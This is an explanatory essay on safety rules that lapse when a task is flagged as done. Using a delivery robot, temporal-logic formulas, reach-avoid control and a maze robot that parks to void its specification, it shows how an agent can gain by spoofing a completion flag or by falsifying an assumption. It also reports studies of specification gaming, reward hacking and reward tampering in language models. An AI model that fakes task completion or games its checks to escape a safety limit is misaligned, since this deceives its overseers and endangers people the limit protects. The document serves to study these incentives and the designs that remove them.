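# Safety rules that expire when a task is done, and the incentives they create

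## What it means for a safety rule to expire

An expiring constraint is a limit on conduct that stops applying once a stated event has happened. For example, a delivery robot carrying a parcel along a city pavement may have to keep to walking speed until the delivery record shows the parcel as delivered. After that, it may drive back to its depot as fast as its motor allows. Software agents work under such limits too. A coding assistant may have to leave every file alone until the user approves its plan. Often the agent can influence the event that lifts the limit. The robot can do so because its own driving, and perhaps its own report, leads to the entry in the delivery record.

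The delivery robot is hypothetical, and at least one real speed rule for such machines works differently. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1225. Areas of operation; speed limits* allows a personal delivery device to travel up to 12 miles per hour in a pedestrian area and up to 20 on the side or shoulder of a highway elsewhere. The statute does not mention the parcel, so a robot's limit rises only when it moves to a different area, not when it reports a delivery.

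### Agents, rewards and constraints

Most of the vocabulary for these cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, here the robot's control software. At each time step the world is in some state (where the robot is, how fast it moves, whether the parcel is on board), the agent takes an action, and a new state follows with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard form of this scheme, called a Markov decision process. Each state yields a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the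 task from start to termination.

Everitt and colleagues also separate the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. Suppose the robot gets some reward for each recorded delivery and loses a little for each minute on the road. Its observed reward then depends on what the record shows, while its operator wants the parcels delivered.

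A specification is the written or coded statement of what an agent should achieve and what it must not do. The robot's goal is to deliver a parcel, and its constraint is the speed limit. Let v be the robot's speed, w walking speed, and F the completion flag, a recorded signal that the task is done, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 once something sets it. A permanent constraint requires v ≤ w at every step, while the expiring constraint requires it only at steps where F = 0. Because F is part of the state, and the agent's actions change the state, the policy now helps determine how long the limit lasts.

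### Three endings

A safety rule can expire when a goal flag is set, when the episode ends, or when the agent hands the task to someone else. These cases differ in what records the ending and in whether the agent keeps acting afterward.

The robot's rule ends when a goal flag is set. A scanner at the door, the recipient's signature, or the robot itself might set it. Setting the flag does not by itself stop the agent. In the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, a small training environment, an agent pushes a ball through a maze towards a target, and the code counts the target as reached once the ball is within half a metre of it. If the task is set to continue, a new target normally appears and the agent carries on; otherwise the episode ends. If a constraint lapses at the flag in a continuing task, the agent keeps working under fewer limits.

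When the episode itself ends, the agent takes no further steps until the environment is reset. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes the open-source library of that name, distinguishes two kinds of ending, both of which the environment records. Termination happens when the agent's task reaches a final state, typically success or failure. Truncation happens when time runs out on a run that could have continued.

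Whether an episode ends by termination or truncation changes what an agent learns. After termination there is no further reward, so the learning algorithm sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. After truncation it estimates the reward the agent would have received by continuing. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that would crash shortly after the finish line. If the finish terminates the episode, the crash never happens and the car can ignore it. If the finish only truncates the episode, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, more slowly but more safely. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise argues that an agent meant to keep going beyond the time limit must not treat a timeout as a real ending. Older code often gave the agent no way to tell the two apart, because a single "done" signal covered both, as the Farama Foundation's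 *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains. A safety rule written to expire on that signal would expire whether the agent had completed its task or run out of time.

Termination can spare the agent any costs that further steps would have brought, but it gives the agent no new freedom, since there is no conduct left to limit.

A handoff transfers a task, and the duties attached to it, to another agent, a person or a later stage. The robot might pass its parcel to a concierge, or to a second robot that can climb stairs. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress that delegation involves transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the task. In current software, the outgoing agent often triggers the handoff itself. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes a handoff as a tool that the language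 model calls, for example to transfer a customer to a refund agent, which then takes over the conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* also describes a pattern in which a manager agent calls a specialist for help but remains responsible for the reply. Whether the first agent keeps acting therefore depends on which pattern the developer chose.

A safety rule that a developer has attached to one agent can stop covering a task before the task is finished if another agent takes over. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, automatic checks on input run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on final output run only for the agent that produces it.

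### Done, recorded as done, and free of the duty

In the robot example, three facts are easy to confuse: the parcel is at the right door, the record shows it as delivered, and the speed limit no longer applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on teaching norms to learning agents, uses a distinction from philosophy that helps separate them. A brute fact is a plain state of the world, such as a person leaving a shop with an unpaid item. An institutional fact exists because a rule makes the brute fact count as something else, in this case theft (unless the person is the manager). The parcel's being on the doormat is a brute fact, while its being "delivered" is an institutional fact that depends on what the operator's system accepts as delivery.

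The record and the world can then disagree in either direction:

| | Flag not set | Flag set |
|---|---|---|
| **Parcel not delivered** | The limit applies, as intended | The limit lifts too early |
| **Parcel delivered** | The limit applies longer than it need | The limit lifts, as intended |

An accidental sensor fault or spoofing can produce the top right-hand case. Spoofing means causing the completion flag to be set when the task is not done.

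The duty need not end when the task is truthfully flagged as done. In *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments*, Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues model each clause of a contract as a norm with separate parts: a condition that activates it, a goal that shows whether the agent is complying, and a condition that ends it. Once active, the norm stays in force until the expiration condition holds, even if the circumstances that activated it have passed. An operator could use that separation to keep the robot's speed limit in force until the robot is back in its depot, whatever the record shows about the parcel.

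Their running example also shows who tends to do the recording. A garage repairs a damaged car and notifies the insurance broker that the work is complete. The broker pays unless someone disputes the quality, in which case an expert inspects the car. So the party under the obligation sends the signal, but someone else can contest it before the broker pays. The robot's rule as stated doesn't include a step for contesting the signal.

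### Prohibitions and permissions

The robot's speed limit is a prohibition, so when the limit lapses, the robot is allowed to do more. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) includes a norm of the same form, which forbids a person with a positive Covid-19 swab from leaving the house for the next 15 days. After that, the prohibition ends and the person may go out again.

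When a permission expires, by contrast, the agent may do less than before. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving software agents verifiable identities, a human owner, Alice, lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. The delegation "expires naturally" after the later time. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for controlling what agents can access, calls this temporal delegation and treats it as a special case of authority that holds only under a condition. "No faster than walking pace until delivery" and "faster than walking pace once delivered" are the same rule, despite the different wording, because they allow the same actions.

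An agent may have a reason to rush or fake the end of a task if it will be freer afterwards, and to delay the end if it will be less free. The strength of the incentive to end early depends on the gain from expiry, which is how much more the agent can expect to earn from now on if the constraint is lifted than if it stays. For example, a robot that never needs to go fast gains nothing when a speed limit is lifted.

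The quarantine and Alice's delegation create neither temptation, because each ends at a set date or time that the party concerned can't change. Tying the ending to a task does create temptation. If Alice's agent could trade until it had filled a particular order, it could keep its authority by leaving that order a few shares short.

A learning system can learn not to finish a task if that earns more reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the race. The agent did this to earn points, though, and finishing the race would not have ended any permission it had.

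### Why rules have an end at all

Many duties have a natural end. A quarantine has a purpose only while the patient may be infectious, and a repair contract has little left to regulate once the repaired car is back in use. Prohibitions need an explicit ending more than obligations do. In the 2021 norm-monitoring framework, performing the regulated action fulfils an obligation but violates a prohibition. A pupil who must be in class within five minutes of the bell fulfils the duty by walking in. A robot that must not speed has no such action available, so whoever writes the rule has to name some other event that ends it or leave it in force forever.

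A safety rule that never expires can block the work it was meant to make safe. Anthropic documents a "plan mode" for Claude Code, its coding agent, in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, but does not edit the source code. In most sessions, edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, which ends the mode and lets the agent start editing. If the block never ended, the agent could not carry out the approved plan. Because a person gives the approval, the agent loses the easiest way to fake it, although a misleading plan might still be approved.

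A good expiry condition ends a duty when the reason for it ends. The robot's rule fails that test because an empty robot endangers people on the pavement as much as a loaded one. Arizona's limit depends on the place, as the danger does. Operators may still prefer to rely on the delivery record, because software can read it easily and an empty robot that returns slowly is late for its next job.

### Gaming and tampering

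An agent can get the flag without making the delivery in more than one way. One is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their example, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

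Reward tampering goes further. Instead of doing the task, the agent changes the process that computes the reward, or the data which that process reads. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. They don't count gaming as reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues draw the boundary more loosely, and count tampering among the problems that any solution to specification gaming must deal with. Every specification is stored somewhere, on a computer or in a person's head, and an agent acting in the world may be able to reach it.

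The narrower usage is clearer for the robot. Leaving the parcel at the wrong flat because the scanner checks only the street address is gaming. Writing "delivered" directly into the database is reward tampering if the fee depends on that entry. Both are spoofing. If only the speed limiter uses the entry, the robot removes the constraint without tampering with a reward.

Gaming is well documented in current language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured it across a suite of environments and found the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially. Letting a model quit a task it could not do, or telling it not to exploit particular features of the environment, lowered the rate, but not to zero. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned simple grid-world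 safety tests into text and found that frontier models earned high observed reward but failed safety objectives hidden from them. Further training of smaller models did not help, because they settled on whatever earned reward early and never found the safe policy.

Evidence of tampering is more limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models progressed from simple gaming to reward tampering, but they did so in under one percent of cases and after an artificial training curriculum. Retraining did not remove the behaviour.

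Nearly all of this concerns credit for finishing a task. The arm with the Lego block earned reward for seeming to finish, but no safety rule lapsed when it did. A robot that falsely marks its parcel as delivered might want to earn the fee or to escape the speed limit, and the record looks the same either way. To tell which, an experimenter has to remove one motive and keep the other, either by paying nothing for the delivery flag and seeing whether false entries continue, or by keeping the speed limit on after delivery and seeing whether they stop. The remedy also depends on the motive. Paying only when the recipient confirms delivery removes the incentive to lie for the fee, but if the speed limiter still reads the robot's own delivery flag, the robot can lift the limit by setting it. The open questions are when an agent gains by ending a safety rule early or faking its end, whether real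 agents do so for that reason, and which designs remove the gain while still letting the rule expire once it has served its purpose.

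## How expiry is written in formal specifications, and how automatic controllers exploit it

Engineers who want strong assurance about a machine often write its rules in a formal language, so that software can check a design against the rules or build a controller from them. Most of these languages can express a limit that ends when a task is done. Small differences in wording determine what the machine may do after the task, and software that accepts any controller meeting the specification may return one that nobody wanted.

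### Three formulas for one speed limit

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about behaviour over time. A formula is true or false of a trace, which is a sequence of steps, each with a list of the facts that hold at it. "Always p" means that p holds at the current step and every later one, and "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step. "p until q" means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) uses the notation for a hardware controller that must answer requests. One of its formulas requires that whenever there is a request, a grant eventually follows.

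For the delivery robot, let "done" hold whenever the completion flag is up, and "safe" whenever the robot keeps to walking pace. Three ways to write its speed limit look much alike:

- safe until done
- always (if not done, then safe)
- always safe, and eventually done

Suppose that the flag goes up at step 2 and the robot speeds up at step 3:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
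| **Done** | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Safe** | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The trace satisfies both "safe until done" and "always (if not done, then safe)", because the flag is down only at steps 0 and 1, and the robot kept to walking pace at both. It breaks "always safe, and eventually done" at step 3. A spoofed flag at step 2 gives the same three results.

The two expiring versions also differ from each other. A robot that stays under the speed limit forever but never delivers satisfies "always (if not done, then safe)" but breaks "safe until done", which requires the flag to go up at some point. They also differ if the robot collects a second parcel at step 5 and the flag goes back down. The speed limit then returns under "always (if not done, then safe)". But "safe until done" was already true at step 2 and nothing later can make it false, so it limits the robot's speed for the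 first parcel only.

Logicians call the speed limit a safety property because a finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Delivery is a liveness property because it only has to happen eventually, so no finite stretch of behaviour can rule it out while the parcel may still arrive. Either property is easy to achieve alone. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can usually stay safe by never moving, and can reach its goal more easily by ignoring its limits.

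### Reach-avoid control

Control engineers, who work with positions and speeds more than with true-or-false facts, call their counterpart to "safe until done" the reach-avoid task. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists it among five standard tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for computing the states from which a controller can succeed despite the worst possible disturbance. The reach-avoid task requires the system to stay within its constraint only until it reaches the target, whereas the avoid task requires it to do so until a fixed final time.

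Hsu and colleagues describe the task, without disturbances, by two functions of the state s. The target margin l(s) is negative inside the target and positive outside it. The failure margin g(s) is positive in failure states, such as those in which a vehicle has hit something, and negative in allowed ones. A run of the system through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on has the payoff

min over τ of max { l(s_τ), g(s₀), g(s₁), …, g(s_τ) }

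Here τ is a candidate arrival time. For each τ, the expression takes the largest of the target margin at that moment and the failure margins up to then, and the payoff is the smallest result over all τ. It is negative only if the vehicle reaches the target without failing on the way. The value function V(s) is the lowest payoff that any control signal can achieve from s. Some control signal takes the vehicle safely from s to the target exactly when V(s) is zero or negative.

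The value also obeys a recursion, in which s′ is the next state:

V(s) = max { g(s), min { l(s), min over controls of V(s′) } }

The constraint expires once the vehicle is inside the target, because l(s) is then at most zero, so the inner minimum is at most zero however bad the next state is.

For example, take a car heading for a parking bay that runs from 90 to 100 metres along a straight road, with a wall at the far end. If x is the car's position in metres, the margins could be l = |x − 95| − 5 and g = x − 100. The car enters the bay at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop but has only 10. Both margins equal −5 as it passes the middle of the bay, so the value of its approach is −5. That counts as success with five metres to spare, even though the car hits the wall less than a third of a second later at about 17 metres per second.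 A controller that brakes early and stops in the middle of the bay also gets −5, so the value gives no reason to prefer it.

Li, Gong and Herbert (2025), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, state that in a reach-avoid task, the trajectory may leave the target or the constraint set after the system reaches its target. They contrast this with a stabilize-avoid task, in which the constraint holds for ever and the system must settle into an invariant set, a region where the controller can keep it indefinitely.

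This gap can be useful. A system might be unable to stay safe forever from some state but still be able to reach the target safely, and Hsu and colleagues want their method to count such states as successes. Their example is a self-driving car that must not enter an intersection before it reaches a spot where crossing traffic can see it. The constraint is a precondition for entering, so it has no purpose once the car is visible. Their reinforcement learning version is conservative, in that it certifies only states from which the true task is achievable, but this caution applies only until the system reaches the target.

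Some work avoids the question of safety after arrival by assuming that the system stays at its target. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, maximize the probability of reaching a target before any forbidden state, subject to a cap on the probability of ever visiting a forbidden state. That cap would cover the time after arrival, but they also assume that the target is absorbing, which means that the process cannot leave it, so no run can arrive first and fail later. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that switches itself off at the destination, but not for the car in the parking bay, which can leave.

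A reach-avoid controller's payoff does not count anything that happens after arrival, so reckless behaviour then earns it nothing. The car hits the wall because the calculation no longer includes the wall. Faking arrival is not an issue while the target is a physical region. If a designer instead made the target "the flag is up", the computation would search for any control signal that raises the flag, including one that raises it without completing the task.

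### Conditional norms

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs share an environment, usually write rules as conditional norms. These have much the same parts as the contract clauses of Oren and colleagues. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) calls the ending condition a deadline and also attaches a sanction. Its norms lapse when the agent obeys or violates them, or when the deadline condition holds. Despite the name, the deadline can be any state of affairs, such as a car having left the road.

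In one of their examples, cars on a 10-kilometre road must stay below 15 kilometres per hour or pay €10,000, and the designer also wants every car to spend at most 35 minutes there. A car at 15 kilometres per hour takes 40 minutes, so a car that obeys the limit cannot meet the objective. One remedy they suggest for this overly strict rule is to let the limit expire halfway along the road. The car then takes 20 minutes over the first half and can meet the objective by covering the second half in 15 minutes, at 20 kilometres per hour.

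In another of their examples, by contrast, the condition that ends the rule is genuinely met, but too early for the rule's purpose. Vehicles must stay below 50 kilometres per hour until they leave the road, because the designer wants to limit noise in the neighbourhood. Drivers might accelerate as soon as they leave, so the suggested improvement extends the limit to the area around the road and keeps it in force until the vehicle is a kilometre away.

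Dell'Anna and colleagues assume perfect monitoring of every condition, which rules out spoofing, but their definitions can still describe the effect of an imperfect flag. One norm relaxes another if its deadline condition holds in more states, all else being equal. Suppose the robot's flag goes up after every real delivery, and sometimes after a false report. Then "until the flag is up" relaxes "until the parcel is delivered", and an operator who substitutes the flag for the delivery has loosened the rule, perhaps without noticing.

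Deadlines have opposite effects on obligations and prohibitions. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* observes that an obligation without a deadline cannot be violated. Such an obligation therefore gives no incentive to act. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), an agent complies with a prohibition if it has not carried out the forbidden action by the deadline, when the prohibition ends. The prohibition starts when the agent completes a triggering action, so an agent could avoid it by stopping just short of completing that action.

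*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) separates a norm's deadline from the condition that deactivates it, and adds a repair and a punishment. A ban on littering in a plaza starts when someone enters and ends when they leave. Dropping rubbish violates the ban and activates a second norm, which requires the person to pick the rubbish up within a few time steps or pay a fine. This second norm ends when the person picks up the rubbish, so leaving the plaza does not end it.

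A designer could also attach a sanction to a norm's expiry. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) separates sanction rules from the norms that trigger them, and a norm can trigger a sanction by being fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive. An agent must then carry out the sanction. In one example, an agent called Bob has two seconds to fine Alice, and a further rule provides for removing Bob from the system.

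A norm can also end wrongly without anyone cheating. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, criticize a simple form of obligation that counts as discharged once the record contains the required action. Unless someone deletes the old entry, it can also discharge the next obligation of the same kind. For the delivery robot, the flag from the last parcel would still be set, so no speed limit would apply to the new one.

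### When the specification rests on an assumption

An agent subject to norms still chooses its own behaviour, whereas in reactive synthesis a program constructs the agent's whole strategy from a specification. The program treats everything outside the controller, called the environment, as an opponent and looks for a strategy that meets the specification whatever the environment does.

Many sensible specifications are impossible to meet if the environment can do anything. In a hardware example from Chatterjee and colleagues, every request must eventually receive a grant, but the grant signal must stay low in the step after any cancel signal. An environment that sends "cancel" at every step makes grants impossible, so the designer has to assume something about the environment. Assuming that "cancel" never comes makes the specification achievable, but the resulting system would ignore that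 signal.

One of their subtler assumptions is also an expiring constraint, but on the environment. While a request is waiting, the environment must eventually stop sending "cancel". Every restriction on the environment lapses as soon as the system breaks its own rule about when to keep the grant signal low. The environment cannot break that rule on the system's behalf, whereas the delivery robot can produce the event that frees it.

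Adding an assumption gives the specification the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a sports coach who promises the team's owners a win provided that no player gets injured. The coach can work hard to win, or can injure a player in the last few minutes, which also keeps the promise because a conditional with a false condition is true.

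In their technical example, a system must answer each request with a grant at the next step. The assumption is that requests keep coming for ever and that no request repeats before a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment can make only one request, because it must wait for a grant before making another. The assumption is then false, so the system has met its specification by doing nothing.

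Many synthesis tools use a restricted class of specifications called GR(1), for which solutions are much faster to compute. The usual GR(1) rules are stricter about safety properties, requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The silent system fails under these rules because it misses a grant before the environment has broken any safety assumption. But Bloem and colleagues show that staying silent works again if the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually. The system can then withhold grants forever, because it doesn't break that guarantee at any particular step.

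### A robot that parks for ever

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show an existing tool, slugs, producing this kind of solution. In their example, a robot shares a maze of three columns and two rows with a moving obstacle, which is really another robot.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | Robot's goal | | Obstacle's goal |
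| **Lower row** | Obstacle's goal and start | | Robot's goal and start |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the middle column is the only way between the rows. In each round the obstacle moves first, by at most one cell, and the robot sees that move before making its own. Neither may enter an occupied cell. The robot must keep visiting both of its goals forever. It could not do this if the obstacle stayed in a middle cell forever, so the specification assumes that the obstacle also keeps visiting both of its own goals.

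In one cooperative solution, the robot waits in its lower right corner until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, and then enters the lower middle cell. It waits there until the obstacle reaches the upper right corner. The upper middle cell is now free, so the robot moves up and then left to its other goal. The same manoeuvre in reverse takes both of them back, and the cycle can repeat for ever.

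The strategy from slugs begins in the same way and then departs from it:

1. If the obstacle sets off at once into the middle passage, the robot waits in its corner until the obstacle has gone to the upper row.
2. The robot then drives along the lower row to the lower left corner, which is one of the obstacle's goals, and stays there for ever.
3. If the obstacle hesitates at the start instead, the robot moves into the middle passage and stays there for ever. The obstacle's corner has no other exit.

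In either case the obstacle can no longer keep visiting both of its goals. This makes the assumption false, so the specification requires nothing of the robot, which never visits the upper left corner.

The standard algorithm assigns ranks to states and builds the controller's strategy from those ranks. Majumdar and colleagues show that the ranks can fail to distinguish states where the controller can force a visit to its own goal from states where it can block the environment forever from reaching the environment's goal. Both count as winning, and the algorithm does not favour either.

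The standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy for all five maze sizes tested, up to 20 rows or 63 columns. The authors then let the obstacle move two cells per round and jump over the robot, so that the robot could no longer falsify the assumption. With the robot's goals unchanged, the same algorithm returned strategies that carried out the task at all five sizes.

### How closely the maze matches an expiring rule

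An expiring rule has the form "if not done, then safe". The maze specification has the form "if the obstacle keeps reaching its goals, then the robot keeps reaching its own". In both, the agent can make the "if" part false by its own actions, and the whole statement then holds whatever the agent does. The delivery robot does this by getting the flag raised, and the maze robot does it by parking.

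An expiring speed limit differs in timing from the plain form of "assumption implies guarantee". The speed limit applies at each step, so a flag that goes up at step 2 does not excuse anything the robot did at step 1. The plain formula is evaluated once over the whole infinite trace, so an assumption that fails late also excuses every earlier lapse. The stricter GR(1) rules remove that retroactive excuse for safety guarantees, which brings them closer to an expiring speed limit.

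The maze robot also differs from a delivery robot that spoofs its flag, because it gets out of its work, whereas the delivery robot may get out of a safety limit. The maze robot spoofs nothing, since the assumption really has become false. It most closely resembles an agent that ends a rule early by real but unwelcome means.

The maze robot also gains nothing by parking. A strategy that blocks the obstacle and one that visits every goal count equally as wins, and slugs returned the blocking one. Removing the incentive for such behaviour may therefore not prevent it. If an agent is exactly indifferent between doing the task and voiding the rule, it may do either, and the choice can depend on details of the algorithm that the designer never considered.

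### Keeping the assumption possible

As a repair, Majumdar and colleagues propose a further requirement on strategies, which they call non-conflictingness. After any finite stretch of play that the strategy allows, the environment must have some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions while the controller still follows its strategy. The parked robot violates this requirement because, once it has settled in the lower left corner, no continuation brings the obstacle back to that goal.

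Non-conflictingness cannot be written as one more temporal formula and given to the existing tool, because such a formula is true or false of each trace separately, while non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened. Suppose a recording of the maze shows the robot staying in the lower left corner forever while the obstacle stays in the upper right. The robot may be one that never moves, or one that would have left the corner as soon as the obstacle came towards it. Both would produce the same recording, but only the robot that never moves has taken away the obstacle's chance.

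The same argument applies to every other path the obstacle might take while the robot sits still. For each path, some considerate strategy would have produced the same recording, because it sits still for exactly that sequence of moves and gives way after any other. A formula that permits all the considerate strategies must therefore permit every recording of the blocking robot, and so the blocking robot itself. Majumdar and colleagues make the same point with a small graph. Every state in it has a path to the environment's goal, so the full set of traces passes the test. One of those traces loops forever without visiting the goal, and a system that allowed only that trace would fail it.

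They therefore change the algorithm, not the formula. The new version adds one more level to the nested calculation of winning states, so that it no longer counts blocking the environment from its goal as progress. In some specifications, the controller could meet all its guarantees even though some of the environment's assumptions had not come true. In those cases, the method adds the unmet assumptions to the controller's goals, which makes the robot responsible for ensuring that the obstacle reaches its destination.

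Considerate strategies take longer to compute and have more states than blocking strategies, because a robot that blocks by parking has little left to plan. In the original maze, the blocking strategy had 10 states and the considerate one 46. With 20 rows and 20 goals for each side, the figures were 64 and 5,799, and computing time rose from 21 seconds to 201. In theory, computing time grows no faster with the size of the problem than it does for the standard method.

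Non-conflictingness guarantees only that some continuation exists, and the environment may be unable to use it. Majumdar and colleagues imagine an obstacle that must return to the lower left corner to recharge its battery before it can go to the upper right. Their robot is blocking its way while waiting for it to reach the upper right. The strategy still counts as non-conflicting because the model does not include the battery.

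*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) still uses the ordinary definition of winning, in which a strategy wins if every play that follows it satisfies the specification. That condition applies to each play separately, so it cannot include non-conflictingness.

### Other definitions, applied to a rule that should end

Bloem and colleagues compare several alternatives by how they rank the possible outcomes. The numbers below have no meaning beyond their order within a column:

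| Assumption | Guarantee | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Holds | Broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fails | Met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Fails | Broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the standard ranking, a controller that breaks the assumption and does no work scores as well as one that does everything right. The error-resilient ranking rewards meeting the guarantee in all circumstances, so the maze robot scores higher if it visits its goals. But a controller that can't meet its guarantee still scores higher by breaking the assumption too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Only the cooperative ranking makes breaking the assumption and failing the guarantee the worst outcome.

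Other definitions limit which strategies are acceptable instead of ranking outcomes. A best-effort system may force the assumption to fail only if every other system that achieves the guarantee would also make the assumption impossible from the same position. An assumption-preserving system never prevents the environment from fulfilling the assumption, which is close to what Majumdar and colleagues later required. Assumption compatibility applies to the specification itself and requires that the environment be able to make the assumption true whatever the system does. Every system the tool produces from a compatible specification is assumption-preserving. Bloem and colleagues consider compatibility a rather strong condition, and the original maze fails it because an obstacle cannot reach a corner where a robot has parked.

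Several research groups require assumptions to meet a condition of this kind. Chatterjee and colleagues require that some environment can satisfy the assumption without restricting the system's outputs. In *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023), an environment strategy enforces a safety specification if the specification holds against every agent strategy. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) defines enforcement in the same way for both the agent and the environment.

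Assume-guarantee synthesis is more cooperative. It looks for two processes that together meet both specifications, and each must keep working if the other is replaced by any version that still meets its own specification. Suppose one process sends a signal repeatedly, but never twice in a row, and the other must repeat each signal one step later. A receiver built to expect a signal every third step fails when the timing changes, but one that copies each signal it receives works with any valid sender. The solution in *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games* (2024) is also not purely adversarial, because any combination of strategies that fits it leaves the environment able to satisfy its own assumptions. None of the approaches in the 2014 survey met all four goals that Bloem and colleagues set: being correct, continuing to meet guarantees when assumptions fail, continuing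 to try when success is uncertain, and cooperating.

For an expiring rule, assumption compatibility would mean choosing an ending that the agent cannot influence, as with the quarantine that ends on a fixed date. The delivery robot's limit fails that test because the robot's job is to bring about the event that ends the limit. Assumption preservation fits even less well because, applied literally, it would forbid the robot from ever making "not done" false, and so from delivering.

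The maze robot should never make its assumption false, but the delivery robot should end its speed limit, as long as it does so by delivering the parcel. A temporal formula can distinguish delivering the parcel from only raising the flag if, and only if, the trace records the delivery separately from the flag. The operator could then add the requirement "always, if the flag is up, the parcel has been delivered". Checking this requires evidence of the delivery that does not come from the flag.

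## When expiry gives an agent a reason to end the rule

The maze robot gained nothing by parking, but a delivery robot that earns more at full speed does gain when its speed limit ends. The larger that gain, the more effort or risk the robot has reason to accept to end the limit early.

### The gain from expiry

Suppose an agent is in state s with a fixed number of steps left. Let V_free(s) be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn from then on without the constraint. Let V_bound(s) be the highest that any policy can earn while obeying the constraint at every remaining step. The gain from expiry is the difference:

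G(s) = V_free(s) − V_bound(s)

This difference cannot be negative if the end of the constraint changes nothing else. A free agent can still follow any policy that obeys the constraint, and that policy earns exactly what it would have earned before, so a free agent can always match a bound one. The difference is zero when one of the free agent's best policies obeys the constraint anyway.

The result fails if the rule's expiry also changes the reward or the time available. For example, if the flag ends the robot's working day, the robot has fewer steps in which to collect reward, so finishing may reduce its total reward. The result also fails if people react to the change, for example if pedestrians make way only for robots they know are slow.

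Now take some act that makes the flag more likely to go up. Let q be the probability that the flag goes up without the act and q + p the probability with it. Let k be the cost of the act, including effort, lost time and expected penalties. If the constraint otherwise stays in force to the end, the agent expects V_bound + qG without the act and V_bound + (q + p)G − k with it. The act pays when

pG > k

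The starting probability q cancels out. If the gain is 20 points, even an act that raises the probability of lifting the rule by 0.1 is worth up to 2 points.

The formula treats the flag as a single opportunity, so the constraint lapses either now or never. If the constraint will lapse later anyway, an agent that ends it now gains only what it can get from being unconstrained until then.

### The delivery robot in numbers

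Suppose the delivery robot has 20 steps. It earns points for the distance it covers, 2 a step at walking pace and 3 a step once the speed limit is lifted. It earns nothing for the delivery itself, so the flag benefits it only by lifting the limit. An honest delivery takes 10 steps. A false confirmation takes no time, but the operator checks some deliveries and penalizes the robot, so each false confirmation loses it 4 points on average.

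| Policy | Steps under the limit | Free steps | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver honestly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Spoof at once | 0 | 20 | 4 | 56 |
| Never finish | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Expiry at the start is worth 60 − 40 = 20 points. But a robot that could deliver honestly does not gain all 20 by spoofing, because the rule would expire after 10 steps anyway. By spoofing, it avoids 10 constrained steps, which gains it 1 point each, and loses 4 points, which leaves the 6-point advantage in the table.

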